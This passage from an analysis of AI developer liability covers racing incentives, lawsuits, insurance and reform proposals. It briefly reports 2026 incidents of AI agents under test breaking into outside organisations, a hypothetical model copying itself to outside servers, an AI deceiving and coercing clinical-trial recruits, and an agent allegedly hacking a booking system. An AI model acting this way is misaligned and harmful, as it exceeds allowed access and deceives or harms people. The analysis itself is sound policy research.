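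Gauriot and Wisniewska conclude that higher fines deterred drivers when combined with more points, but not on their own. The threat of suspension is a plausible explanation, because drivers can't avoid it by paying. But the fine for the 11–12 km/h group also more than doubled, while no other group's fine rose by more than about 68 percent. The effect of the points therefore can't be separated from the effect of the larger fine increase.

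Their review of earlier research also suggests that the form of a penalty matters. Dušek and Traxler (2021) found that getting a speeding ticket greatly reduced later speeding, but that a higher fine added little. Kaila (2026) found that fines based on income strongly deterred extreme offenders. A developer might similarly care more about losing permission to operate, or about damages that are large relative to its wealth, than about a moderate increase in damages it can afford. This is only an analogy, and a company's lawyers and accountants may weigh the amount more carefully than a driver does.

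The reform also gave drivers a reason to blame someone else. The owner of a speeding car is responsible unless they name another driver, and lying about this is a crime. Fixed cameras photograph the driver from the front, but mobile cameras may photograph the car from behind, which makes a false claim harder to disprove.

Before the reform, owners transferred about 1.6 percent of mobile-camera fines to someone else. After it, the rate rose by roughly 0.5 to 1 percentage point for offences at 11 or 12 km/h over the limit. There was no clear increase for fixed cameras or for offences where only the fine went up, as one would expect if owners were trying to avoid penalty points.

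The evidence for this shift is weaker than the evidence for deterrence. The main estimate of the jump at the date of the reform isn't statistically significant (p = 0.112), although month-by-month comparisons show a lasting increase. The records also don't show whether the person named was really driving. Some owners may have started correcting the record because the penalty had become worth the trouble of avoiding.

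Shifting blame could matter more for AI developers, which can write contracts that make their customers responsible for accidents. Suppose both laboratories in the running example face a bill of 5 units, enough to deter either from starting a race. If each could pass two fifths of that bill to its customers without lowering its prices, its own bill would fall to 3 units, which is inside the valley, and starting a race would become worthwhile even though the law had not changed. If customers instead demanded a discount equal to the risk they took on, each laboratory would still bear the full 5 units.

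### Innovation and accidents in other industries

Companies respond to liability in more ways than individual drivers do, partly because they can change what they develop. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews research on liability and safety to find when insurers can reduce accidents. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a professional interest in the answer, though the company did not fund the research.

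One of the studies he cites, by Viscusi and Moore (1993), comes closest to the shape of a liability valley. In this study of product liability, research and innovation, more liability moves companies' incentives to innovate in one direction over part of the range and in the opposite direction when liability is already high.

This is evidence against assuming that doubling liability doubles its effect. But spending on research is a different decision from starting an unsafe race. A company can use research to make a product safer, to release it sooner, or both. The valley also occurs only if a rival stops matching as its own liability bill rises, whereas research spending could change in an industry with no such rival. The study therefore doesn't show that moderate liability encourages unsafe first moves.

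Trout also cites work by Polinsky and Shavell in which greater liability sometimes has little or no effect on product safety. Part of his explanation is that when the victims are customers, a company that sells a dangerous product can lose sales and its reputation even without lawsuits, so liability adds less reason to be careful. Liability should matter more when the victims are outsiders, who never chose the product and can't punish the company by buying from someone else.

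Some of the most worrying AI accidents are of this second kind. Trout gives the example of a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits serious cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Studies of product liability may therefore understate how much liability could affect a developer's precautions against such accidents, if the developer can pay.

Environmental damage is a closer comparison, because it too harms people who aren't party to any sale. Trout cites Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) and Boomhower (2019) as strong evidence that companies in this field take less care when they can't pay for the damage they might do, which is the judgment-proof problem described in the last section. Boomhower's study of drilling companies also provides evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. The studies are weaker evidence about racing, because a driller that skimps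 on safety mainly saves money, while an AI developer may also gain a lead that changes what its rivals do.

### An experiment on the first unsafe move

None of these studies varies how much liability a company faces when it can make the first unsafe move while a rival watches. In Domingos and Han's game, players made their first choice simultaneously and owed nothing to outsiders. The contest experiments by Wu and Bayer varied who paid a fine, but their teams also chose simultaneously. Speeding drivers weren't competing for a prize. Domingos and Han list liability among the additions that future experiments should test.

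A direct experiment could use the payoffs of the running example. One participant, A, would decide whether to finish testing or race. If A chose to finish testing, the game would end. If A raced, the other participant, B, would see this and decide whether to race too.

Each player who raced would have a 10 percent chance of causing 60 units of harm to a bystander. The bystander should actually lose the money, since some participants may hold back out of concern for others and not because of liability. Depending on the group, the racer would have to pay one sixth, one half or five sixths of the harm, which makes the expected bill 1, 3 or 5 units. The actual payment could be as high as 50 units, so every player would need to start with at least that much. Players with less would be judgment-proof, meaning they couldn't pay in full, and the largest expected bill would be below 5.

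In a second version of the game, A and B would choose at the same time without seeing each other. If participants cared only about their own expected earnings and predicted each other correctly, A would behave as follows.

| Expected bill | How often A races when B can respond | How often A races when the choices are secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | Always |
| 3 | Always | Half the time |
| 5 | Never | Never |

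Real people would not follow these predictions exactly, so researchers should look for the overall pattern. The results would support a valley if, when B can respond, A races more often at a bill of 3 than at either 1 or 5, and B matches much less often at 3 than at 1. A should not show the same increase at 3 when the choices are secret. The researchers could also pay A a small reward for correctly predicting B's response, which would show whether A started racing because it expected B to hold back.

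The experiment would need to be larger than Domingos and Han's, which had between 49 and 70 pairs at each level of risk. If 20 percent of A players raced when the bill was 1 and 35 percent raced when it was 3, a standard calculation shows that researchers would need about 140 pairs for each bill to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Testing three bills in both versions would take roughly 1,700 people.

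A stricter check would add a group in which the slower player earns nothing instead of 2 units. This change removes the valley, so A should no longer start a race at a bill of 3. If A players still raced just as often at that bill, something other than the rival's expected response would have to explain their behaviour.

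## How much liability do AI developers face now?

Courts have decided very little about AI, so developers have to guess what share of the harm they would pay for, whereas participants in an experiment can be told exactly. As of December 2026, developers in the United States are liable mainly under ordinary negligence and product liability law, and no court appears to have made one pay damages after a trial over a death or injury involving a chatbot. A rough estimate of a wealthy developer's share of the harm is 2 to 38 percent for a small injury that the victim can prove, and below 1 percent for a catastrophe.

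### What American claimants must prove

Each state has its own tort law, but a claimant can usually try three kinds of claim.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed a duty of care and broke it, and this caused a foreseeable injury | Showing what reasonable care required and tracing the injury to the model |
| Product liability | The system is a product with a defective design or inadequate warnings, and the defect caused the injury | Persuading the court that software is a product |
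| Abnormally dangerous activity | The developer's activity belongs in this category and caused the injury | Courts rarely add activities to the category |

Negligence covers the widest range of cases, but the duty of care is narrower for purely financial or emotional losses than for physical injury and property damage. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend that duty to cases in which a model causes such losses by acting much as a serious human wrongdoer would, so victims in those cases can't count on winning now.

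A claim is harder to win when a criminal used the model to do the damage. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts now tend to excuse a company for someone else's misuse only if the company could not have foreseen it, and they expect the industry's own warnings to count as evidence that misuse is foreseeable. Anthropic has since added to that evidence by telling investors in October 2026 that bad actors could use its models for cyberattacks, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable misuse, and they could treat AI developers the same way.

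Product liability can make a fault easier to prove because its malfunction doctrine says a jury may infer a defect from the way a product failed. For example, Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court could find fault without examining the software. However, van der Merwe and colleagues found in 2024 that courts usually did not treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical one. Ramakrishnan also doubts that product liability applies to models that a company uses only internally.

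Courts decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, and so subject to strict liability, by considering how large the risk is, whether reasonable care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is and how common it is. Only a few companies develop the most advanced models, which helps a claimant, but the models' usefulness helps the developer. Courts also seldom apply this kind of strict liability to dangerous objects after the maker has sold them. A claimant would therefore have a better argument about a model that escaped during testing than about one already on the market.

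### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product, and imposes strict liability for AI products released from 9 December 2026 (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can collect the full amount from any of them.

Claimants under the directive still have to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. Only individuals can claim, so a company whose network an AI agent had broken into would need another legal basis. The older rules still apply to models released before the start date, so the directive doesn't help the victims of the 2026 incidents.

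### Lawsuits against chatbot developers

In May 2025, a federal court in Florida issued the best-known ruling on whether a chatbot is a product. It allowed Megan Garcia's claims over defective design and inadequate warnings to proceed. Garcia had sued the chatbot company Character.ai, Google and Google's parent company in 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide.

Lawyers disagree about what the court decided. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), the court treated the chatbot as a product because Garcia's complaint concerned specific design features. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so it had to assume that Garcia's version of the facts was true. In early 2026, before any trial, Character.ai and Google agreed to settle several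 families' lawsuits.

The largest group of cases concerns ChatGPT. In February 2026, a court in San Francisco coordinated twelve lawsuits against OpenAI in which the claimants allege that the chatbot reinforced delusions or encouraged suicide. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the motion that led to the order. Of the eight cases it describes, five involve a death. In four, the claimants argue that OpenAI was negligent because it broke California's criminal ban on deliberately helping someone to commit suicide.

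OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", and if the court agreed, product liability would not apply. Thubron reported in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company also argued, in reply to the Raine family's lawsuit, that the chatbot did not cause the 16-year-old's death and that he had broken its terms of service. A jury that accepted only part of that defence could still find OpenAI liable but assign some of the fault to the user, which would reduce the damages.

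New lawsuits keep arriving, and no ruling so far settles whether OpenAI is liable. In April 2026, a federal judge let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, continue its lawsuit. The judge decided only that the case could run alongside a state court case over his mother's death (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In September, OpenAI asked a Florida court to dismiss a claim about a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation, announced three more lawsuits in October.

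A social media case gives these claimants some encouragement. A California jury held Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a minor and awarded millions of dollars, and the judge upheld the verdict on 9 June 2026. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* explains that the companies had relied on free-speech rights and on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The judge held that neither defence covered harm from the platforms' design. Meta expects to win on appeal. Chatbots may also raise different questions, because the company's own model writes the words rather than its users.

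Winning a case may not bring a victim much money. Character.ai, which investors valued at $1 billion in 2023, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that the company estimated both its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million. If it had $50 million in assets and $100 million in liabilities, its creditors together would receive at most half of what they were owed.

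The company hopes to use the bankruptcy to resolve all the legal claims against it, including those from US states. The lawsuits may not have caused its collapse, since it was also losing $8 million to $9 million a month, largely on computing and staff. Google had licensed its technology and rehired its founders in 2024, so the company had lost some of what made it valuable before the claims were resolved.

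### Insurers' exclusions for AI

Insurance could help a developer pay damages, but insurers are becoming more cautious about AI. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes the standard policy wording for most American commercial insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*, the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. Of the other two, one applies only to personal and advertising injury, and the other only to liability for products and completed work.

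By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions with regulators in 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. This number overstates how much coverage has changed so far, because an insurer can file an exclusion without using it. AIG, for example, told regulators it had no plans to implement the exclusions it had requested, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Bloomberg Law describes the use of these exclusions so far as limited, and the law firm Jones Day found in *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) that traditional policies still covered many AI losses.

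The insurance policies available to AI developers are too small to cover the largest companies' potential liabilities. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that specialist insurers put the potential liabilities of the biggest AI companies in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models only up to $50 million. The head of another AI insurer, Testudo, said that the largest companies would buy billions of dollars of cover but nobody sells it. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophe could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and possibly of the whole industry, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*.

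An exclusion in a developer's insurance policy doesn't change what the developer owes. A rich developer that loses its coverage has to pay the damages itself, which gives it more reason to be careful. If the developer is poor, its victims lose a source of compensation. Exclusions in customers' policies could also increase a developer's share, because an uninsured customer may be unable to pay its part of the damages, and the victim may then pursue the developer for the rest.

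### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, AI agents under test broke into outside organisations, much like the escaped worm that van der Merwe and colleagues had imagined. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, and that a malicious software package from one model had run on 15 systems.

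Some of the usual problems of proof do not arise in these incidents, because the developers acknowledged that their models were involved and no outside criminal had misused them. A claimant would still have to show that the tests were careless and that the break-in caused a loss the law recognises. If the only losses were staff time and investigation costs, the narrower duty to avoid causing purely financial harm could be an obstacle. Product liability is also a poor fit, because the agents were taking part in tests and the victims had not bought anything.

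There seems to be no public estimate of the victims' losses, and there is no sign that anyone has sued over the break-ins or received damages. This is weak evidence about the liability share, since only a few months have passed and companies can settle privately. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face attack. According to Axios, this could lead to action under consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws.

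The developers changed their behaviour long before any court judgment. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had suspended external cybersecurity tests and some riskier training. In late September, OpenAI held back a new model after the model did badly in safety evaluations, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

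Fear of damages may have contributed to these decisions, but the companies had other reasons to pause: official investigations, bad publicity, and the need to regain control of their own systems. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public. The pauses show that a developer may slow down while its rivals are close behind, but they don't show that liability was the cause.

### How jurors divide the fault

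If a case reaches a jury, the developer's share of the liability depends partly on whom the jurors blame. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases. In one, an AI system deleted a business's data after the person in charge of the server ignored advice to make backups. The participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that deployed it.

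About 36 percent of participants assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one case. A court can't do this, because an AI system is not a legal person and can't pay. The researchers then explained this and asked everyone to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company.

One participant first assigned 10 percent of the fault to the victim, 40 percent to the company, 35 percent to the user and 15 percent to the AI. The second time, the participant assigned 12 percent to the victim, 47 percent to the company and 41 percent to the user, so the company took on only 7 of the AI's 15 percentage points. In 73 percent of the responses that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's fault similarly moved to the victim or the user.

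That figure is based on the assumption that the company should take on all of the AI's fault. One could instead expect everyone's share to grow in proportion, as happened in the example. By that standard, only 27 percent of the responses moved too much fault to the victim or the user. The 27 percent figure is better evidence of a bias against victims and users, but the higher figure matters more to someone who thinks a company should answer for its AI as it does for its employees.

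States also have different rules for converting percentages of fault into damages. The table applies four of these rules to the participant's second answer, assuming total damages of $100,000 and a user who has no money.

| Rule | What the company pays |
|---|---|
| A victim with any fault receives nothing | $0 |
| Each defendant pays only for its own fault | $47,000 |
| A defendant pays for the others only if it has at least 51 percent of the fault | $47,000 |
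| Any defendant at fault can owe everything except the victim's own part | $88,000 |

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether jurors would adjust their findings once they knew about rules that set a threshold for fault. They taught two thirds of the participants a rule with a threshold, and showed all participants the resulting payment as they entered their percentages of fault. Only 10 of 258 responses crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that had learned rules without one. One participant raised the company's fault from 10 percent to exactly 51, and explained the change with a new assumption about what the company had promised.

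Across all the rules, the proportion of findings on the victim's side of the threshold rose by 3.9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval: 0.3 to 7.6), and no single rule had a statistically significant effect. The amount a developer pays therefore probably depends much more on which state's rule applies than on jurors' efforts to get around it. Real juries may behave differently because they deliberate together and hear from lawyers. The company in these cases also deployed the AI system, and a developer that only supplied the model might receive less blame.

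### An estimate of the liability share

The estimate below is for a developer with $131 billion on hand, the amount Anthropic has according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. For the small injury and the cyberattack, the liability share is the portion of the harm that leads to a claim, times the chance that a claim leads to a payment, times the portion of the claimed harm that the developer then pays.

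| | Small provable injury | Large cyberattack | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total harm | $1 million | $1 billion | $10 trillion |
| Portion that leads to a claim | 20–60% | 10–60% | Enough to use up the developer's money |
| Chance that a claim brings a payment | 30–70% | 10–50% | 10–50% |
| Portion paid | 40–90% | 20–80% | 1.3% of the total harm |
| **Liability share** | **2–38%** | **0.2–24%** | **0.1–0.7%** |

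No public figures seem to exist on how often victims of AI accidents file claims or how much they recover, so most of these percentages are guesses. The small injury has the highest share because a saved conversation can show what the chatbot told the victim, and because Character.ai and Google have already settled cases of this kind. The portion paid, 40 to 90 percent, roughly matches the $47,000 and $88,000 in the jury example. But many people with small losses would never sue. Axios describes an Australian whose agent allegedly hacked a booking system to get him into a full fitness class, and the person who lost a place is unlikely to hire a lawyer.

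The range is wider for a cyberattack because the developer's share of the loss depends heavily on who launched it. If a criminal used the model, victims may never discover that AI was involved, and the developer can blame the criminal. If the developer's own agents escaped from a test and the company admitted it, its share would probably be near the top of the range. A less wealthy developer would pay less in either case, since one with $100 million could cover at most a tenth of a $1 billion loss.

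A developer could pay at most $131 billion of the $10 trillion in harm from a catastrophe, or 1.3 percent. The number of victims who sue hardly matters, because claims for even 2 percent of the harm would exceed the developer's money. In the table, the chance of payment is at most one half because judges sometimes limit a company's liability for enormous harms, so the expected payment is at most 0.7 percent of the harm. Investors expected Anthropic to be worth up to $2 trillion, and if victims could collect all of that, this upper limit would rise to 10 percent. But the company would be worth far less after causing a catastrophe, and the suppliers to whom it has promised roughly $800 billion for computing might compete with victims for what was left. If nobody survived to sue, the developer would pay nothing.

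The middle values of the assumptions give shares of about 13 percent for the small injury, 5 percent for the cyberattack and 0.4 percent for the catastrophe. Other reasonable assumptions could easily double or halve these shares. The estimates leave out punitive damages and legal costs, which would increase what the developer pays. They also leave out delay, which weakens the deterrent. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a final judgment can take several years or even decades. If a company discounts the future at 10 percent a year, damages due in five years count for 62 percent of their amount.

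In the running example, where the expected harm is 6 units, the liability valley begins at a share of one third. Only the very top of the range for a small injury is that high. At a share of 5 percent, Laboratory A's expected bill is 0.3 units, so only the fear that Laboratory B will match could hold it back. A more dangerous model could put both laboratories in the valley without any change in the law, because at the same 5 percent share, an expected harm of between 40 and 80 units gives a bill of between 2 and 4.

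## Which liability designs could deter the first unsafe move?

In the running example, Laboratory A's expected bill is below 1 unit at the middle estimates of today's liability shares. A reform that raised the bill above 4 units would stop A from starting a race. A smaller increase could leave it between 2 and 4 units, where Laboratory B no longer matches A's move and A gains by starting. The legal and economic proposals below do not use this example, so the calculations with these two cutoffs are illustrations, not results from that work.

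### Strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that courts should treat frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make developers strictly liable. Under negligence, he writes, a developer that does all the standard testing is unlikely to be liable if someone gets around its safeguards to run a huge internet scam. That is probably true even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians. Weil expects courts to be just as reluctant to ask whether a developer should have released a model at all.

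The choice between negligence and strict liability matters when the first unsafe move breaks no established standard. Suppose the safe course is to wait three months for a kind of test that no company uses yet. If A releases its model without waiting, it may owe nothing under negligence. Under strict liability it could owe as much as 6 units, and B would face the same liability if it also released without waiting.

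But strict liability also applies to the laboratory that waits. If the new test leaves the same 2 percent risk as in the earlier example, racing adds at most 4.8 units to a laboratory's liability. The cutoffs apply to this added amount, so the valley runs from a liability share of about 42 percent to about 83 percent, compared with 33 to 67 percent under negligence.

Strict liability should also increase the share, because victims no longer have to prove carelessness. The middle estimate for a small injury was 13 percent, with half of claims succeeding. If every claim succeeded, the share would be 26 percent and racing would add about 1.2 units to A's bill, so B would still match. With the most favourable assumptions about how many victims sue and how much they collect, the share would be 54 percent, which is inside the valley.

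Critics say strict liability would slow useful innovation. Weil replies that if the benefits of a new model outweigh its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for the harm and carry on. This assumes that they receive most of the benefit. But in Choi and colleagues' model, a firm that keeps only a quarter of the value it creates releases too slowly under full liability.

Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Even if it made AI safer than negligence does, they would be worse off if their insurance costs rose by more than the added safety was worth. This objection seems stronger for customers, who can end up paying for the insurance through higher prices, than for people who never bought the product.

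### Punitive damages for near misses

An ordinary lawsuit cannot make a developer pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it or leaves nobody able to sue. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil therefore proposes charging developers for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse.

Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and some become ill and sue. Nobody wanted the system to behave this way, and the company was lucky that the fault appeared in a trial and not in something larger. Weil would make the company pay for the injuries and also for the catastrophe it risked.

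Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for the punitive damages *S* that one victim receives:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

*N* is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the company trained or deployed the system. *C*ₚ is the victim's loss, and *C*ₜ is all the compensable harm the system was expected to cause. *E*ₚ measures how much precautions against the victim's injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve that risk, and 0.2 if they reduce it by only 10 percent. *E*ₐ is the average of this measure across all compensable injuries.

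On AXRP, Weil imagined a system whose release carried two risks: a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, and a 1 in a million chance of human extinction. With a world population of 8 billion, the first risk adds 100 expected deaths and the second adds 8,000. At $10 million per life, roughly the value American regulators use, *N* is $81 billion. Suppose the system was also expected to cause $810 million in compensable injuries, and one participant lost $1 million. If that injury is as closely related to the catastrophic risk as the average one, the participant receives $100 million in punitive damages. If it is half as closely related, the award is $50 million.

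The jury has to use expected injuries here. Suppose there was only a 10 percent chance of injuries, which would come to $8.1 billion. If they happened, the formula would give $810 billion in punitive damages, so the company's expected payment would be $81 billion, as intended. Weil also suggests that estimating *C*ₜ mainly means working out how much harm the system actually did. A jury that did this would divide by $8.1 billion and award $81 billion in total, so the company would have expected to pay for only a tenth of the risk it created.

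An award of $810 billion is more than any developer could pay, so the method works only when near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Weil writes that if there are 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With ten near misses per catastrophe, they can cover only ten times that loss. Given his $10 billion limit for current policies, the maximum is $10 trillion in the first case and $100 billion in the second. Covering extinction, valued at $10 million for each of 8 billion lives, would require 8 million near misses per catastrophe.

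In the running example, suppose victims collect one sixth of what a laboratory owes, so the expected bill is 1 unit. Releasing an untested model also creates an uncompensable risk worth 12 units. Because an accident has a 10 percent chance of happening, a court must add 120 units to the damages to charge for that risk. If victims still collect one sixth, the expected bill rises from 1 to 3 for both A and B, and A now has a reason to start. If the uncompensable risk were worth 30 units, the expected bill would be 6 and neither laboratory would race. A laboratory with only 30 units to lose would never face an expected bill above 3, whatever the court awarded.

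Developers might also learn to prevent embarrassing small failures without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil acknowledges this danger in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and replies that juries should give heavy weight to the link between the injury and the catastrophe. Under his formula, a company that halves its small injuries without reducing *N* still owes the same expected punitive damages. But if it eliminates them, it owes nothing, because there is no case in which a court could award damages. For risks that produce few near misses, Weil accepts that governments may need other tools, such as approval before release.

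American law doesn't yet allow such awards. Courts require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and the Constitution limits their size relative to the victim's loss. There is also no precedent for making a defendant pay for harm that didn't happen. Weil thinks courts are unlikely to change all this themselves. A legislature could, and it could act before the first accident, whereas a court has to wait for a case. He is less worried about errors in juries' estimates, since overestimates and underestimates would leave a developer's expected payment about right.

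### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance before training or deploying a dangerous system. A regulator would estimate the worst harm the system could plausibly cause, and the developer could go ahead only if an insurer sold it enough cover at a price it could afford. A chief executive who dismisses catastrophic risk would therefore still have to persuade a more cautious insurer.

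A laboratory's decision to race depends on how much more it pays if it skips its tests. Suppose A and B each have 30 units at stake, so their highest possible bill is 3, and the law now requires them to insure the full 60 units of harm.

| What the insurer can tell | Extra premium for racing | Result when each laboratory can see the other |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a laboratory has finished its tests | 6 | Nobody starts, and B would not match |
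| Only part of the difference in risk | 3 | One laboratory starts |
| Nothing about the tests | 0 | Nobody starts, because B would match |

In the last case, both laboratories would race if they couldn't see each other. The insurer also has to charge the extra premium before the release. If the insurer set its price only once a year, A could drop its tests a month later and pay the same until renewal. Weil's requirement would apply to each deployment, which should prevent this.

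Insurance can also make companies less careful, because somebody else pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout finds that insurance reduces harm when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Insurers can make the customer bear part of each loss, inspect its work, make cover conditional on precautions and refuse to pay after gross negligence. Some also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter rules. Others have underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information.

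An insurer that only prices the risk can still deter A if the price depends on the tests and racing adds more than 4 units. Unlike pricing, safety research can reduce the danger that remains after a laboratory has finished its tests.

Trout favours a narrow insurance mandate that leads to a single specialised insurer for the few largest developers, which would cover the catastrophes that normal policies exclude. He doubts that a broad mandate to buy ordinary cover would achieve much. Ideally the single insurer would be a mutual, owned by its customers. With only one insurer, A couldn't look for a more lenient one. Trout would also ban pure captives, insurers owned by the company they insure, because they leave the risk with the developer.

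Private insurers may refuse to cover the worst risks at any price. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government cover them and charge every developer a compulsory fee based on its risk. Experts, including the developers themselves, would estimate that risk. They would be paid according to the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that rewards honest and careful answers. Because the fee is due before any accident, it can deter a laboratory that could never pay the damages. If racing added 6 units to the fee, even a laboratory with 30 units at stake would keep testing.

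But the experts would have to judge each model before its release. Weil rejects a tax on dangerous AI for this reason. He thinks nobody can yet measure a system's risk in advance, and that an accident would reveal more about that risk.

### Making rivals pay for each other's catastrophes

Friedman (2025) proposes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that the other frontier developers pay whatever damages the responsible one can't. He models this on state guaranty associations, through which American insurers cover a failed insurer's claims. Each developer's share would depend on its risk, estimated from measures such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

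Suppose again that A and B each have 30 units at stake, and A races alone. If its model causes the 60-unit accident, A pays 30 and B must pay the other 30, even though B finished its tests. A's expected bill is still 3, so it still gains by starting. B's expected bill for staying safe rises from zero to 3.

Before this rule, a race by A lowered B's payoff from 5 to 2. Now it lowers B's payoff to −1, so B has twice as much to gain by preventing it. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman hopes that this incentive will lead developers to monitor one another. They might share safety tools, agree to outside audits or set up a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done. He suggests an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate without fear of prosecution.

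B's monitoring can deter A only if B can report A to a regulator or cut off its insurance, because at a bill of 3, B doesn't want to match A. B already had a reason to bargain with A before the rule, since A gained only 1 unit by racing and B lost 3. If the two couldn't enforce a deal then, a larger loss for B doesn't make the deal enforceable. In a larger industry, each company might also leave the monitoring to the others, since each would bear less of the excess. With five developers of equal risk, each safe one would bear only a quarter of it.

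Friedman wants safer companies to owe less, but the computing power and revenue in the formula don't show whether a laboratory has finished its tests. Adding skipped tests to the formula could have the unwelcome effect of widening the valley between B's cutoff and A's. Where several developers share the excess from A's accident, B would owe a larger share if it had matched A by skipping tests. If this added half a unit to B's expected costs, B would stop matching at an ordinary bill of 1.5 instead of 2. A's cutoff would still be 4, because A pays for its own accident and not a share of someone else's.

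Developers may take less care if their rivals will pay part of the damages. Friedman mainly proposes that rivals pay nothing until the responsible company has run out of money. He also considers a lower threshold, because bankruptcy could interrupt important safety work or transfer the company's technology to a worse owner. In the running example, two wealthy laboratories with full liability each face a bill of 6 and don't race. If the threshold were 25 units and rivals paid all damages above it, each laboratory's own bill would fall to 2.5, and one of them would start a race. Friedman suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans, which would bring the bill back to 6 if the laboratory repaid them in full.

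Sharing liability among companies doesn't raise enough money for the largest disasters. Four companies with $131 billion each, the amount Anthropic has on hand, would have $524 billion between them. That is about 3 percent of the $16 trillion that Friedman cites as the estimated cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. He acknowledges that his scheme also depends on courts finding somebody liable.

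### Protection for developers that pass an audit

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes offering developers less liability in return for audited safety work. A government commission would license private organisations to write safety standards and audit each developer that chose to join, normally once a year. A certified developer could not be sued in tort when a customer misused its model. It would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would remain liable for its own use of its models, so the protection would not have covered the break-ins of 2026.

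Ball compares AI to the telephone. Someone who loses money to a telephone fraud can't sue the telephone company, and governments regulate such basic services directly. He thinks it would be nearly impossible to say which misuses of general intelligence a developer could not have foreseen. He also thinks victims would sue whoever had the most money. His example is Manus, a Chinese startup's agent that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. He expects that anyone Manus harmed would find Anthropic the easiest company to sue, however small Anthropic's part in the harm.

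In the running example, the danger is that A might keep its protection while it races. Suppose A and B each face a bill of 5 units, half for misuse by customers and half for what their models do during the laboratories' own work. At that level, neither starts a race. If A could skip its tests and remain certified, its bill would fall to 2.5. B, with the same protection, would also face 2.5 and would not match A's move, so A would start the race.

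If A always lost its protection for skipping the tests, its bill would still be 5. The bill would exceed 4 only if A had more than a 60 percent chance of losing the protection. A yearly audit could easily miss three months of skipped tests. Whether A lost the protection would then depend largely on whether courts treated the omission as gross negligence.

A reliable certificate could strengthen the incentive to test under strict liability. Without one, a careful laboratory would pay 1.2 units for the risk that remains. If half of that came from misuse, certification would save it 0.6 units, and racing would increase its liability by 5.4 units instead of 4.8. Ball also allows for limiting the protection to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million, which would leave developers liable for the largest cases of misuse.

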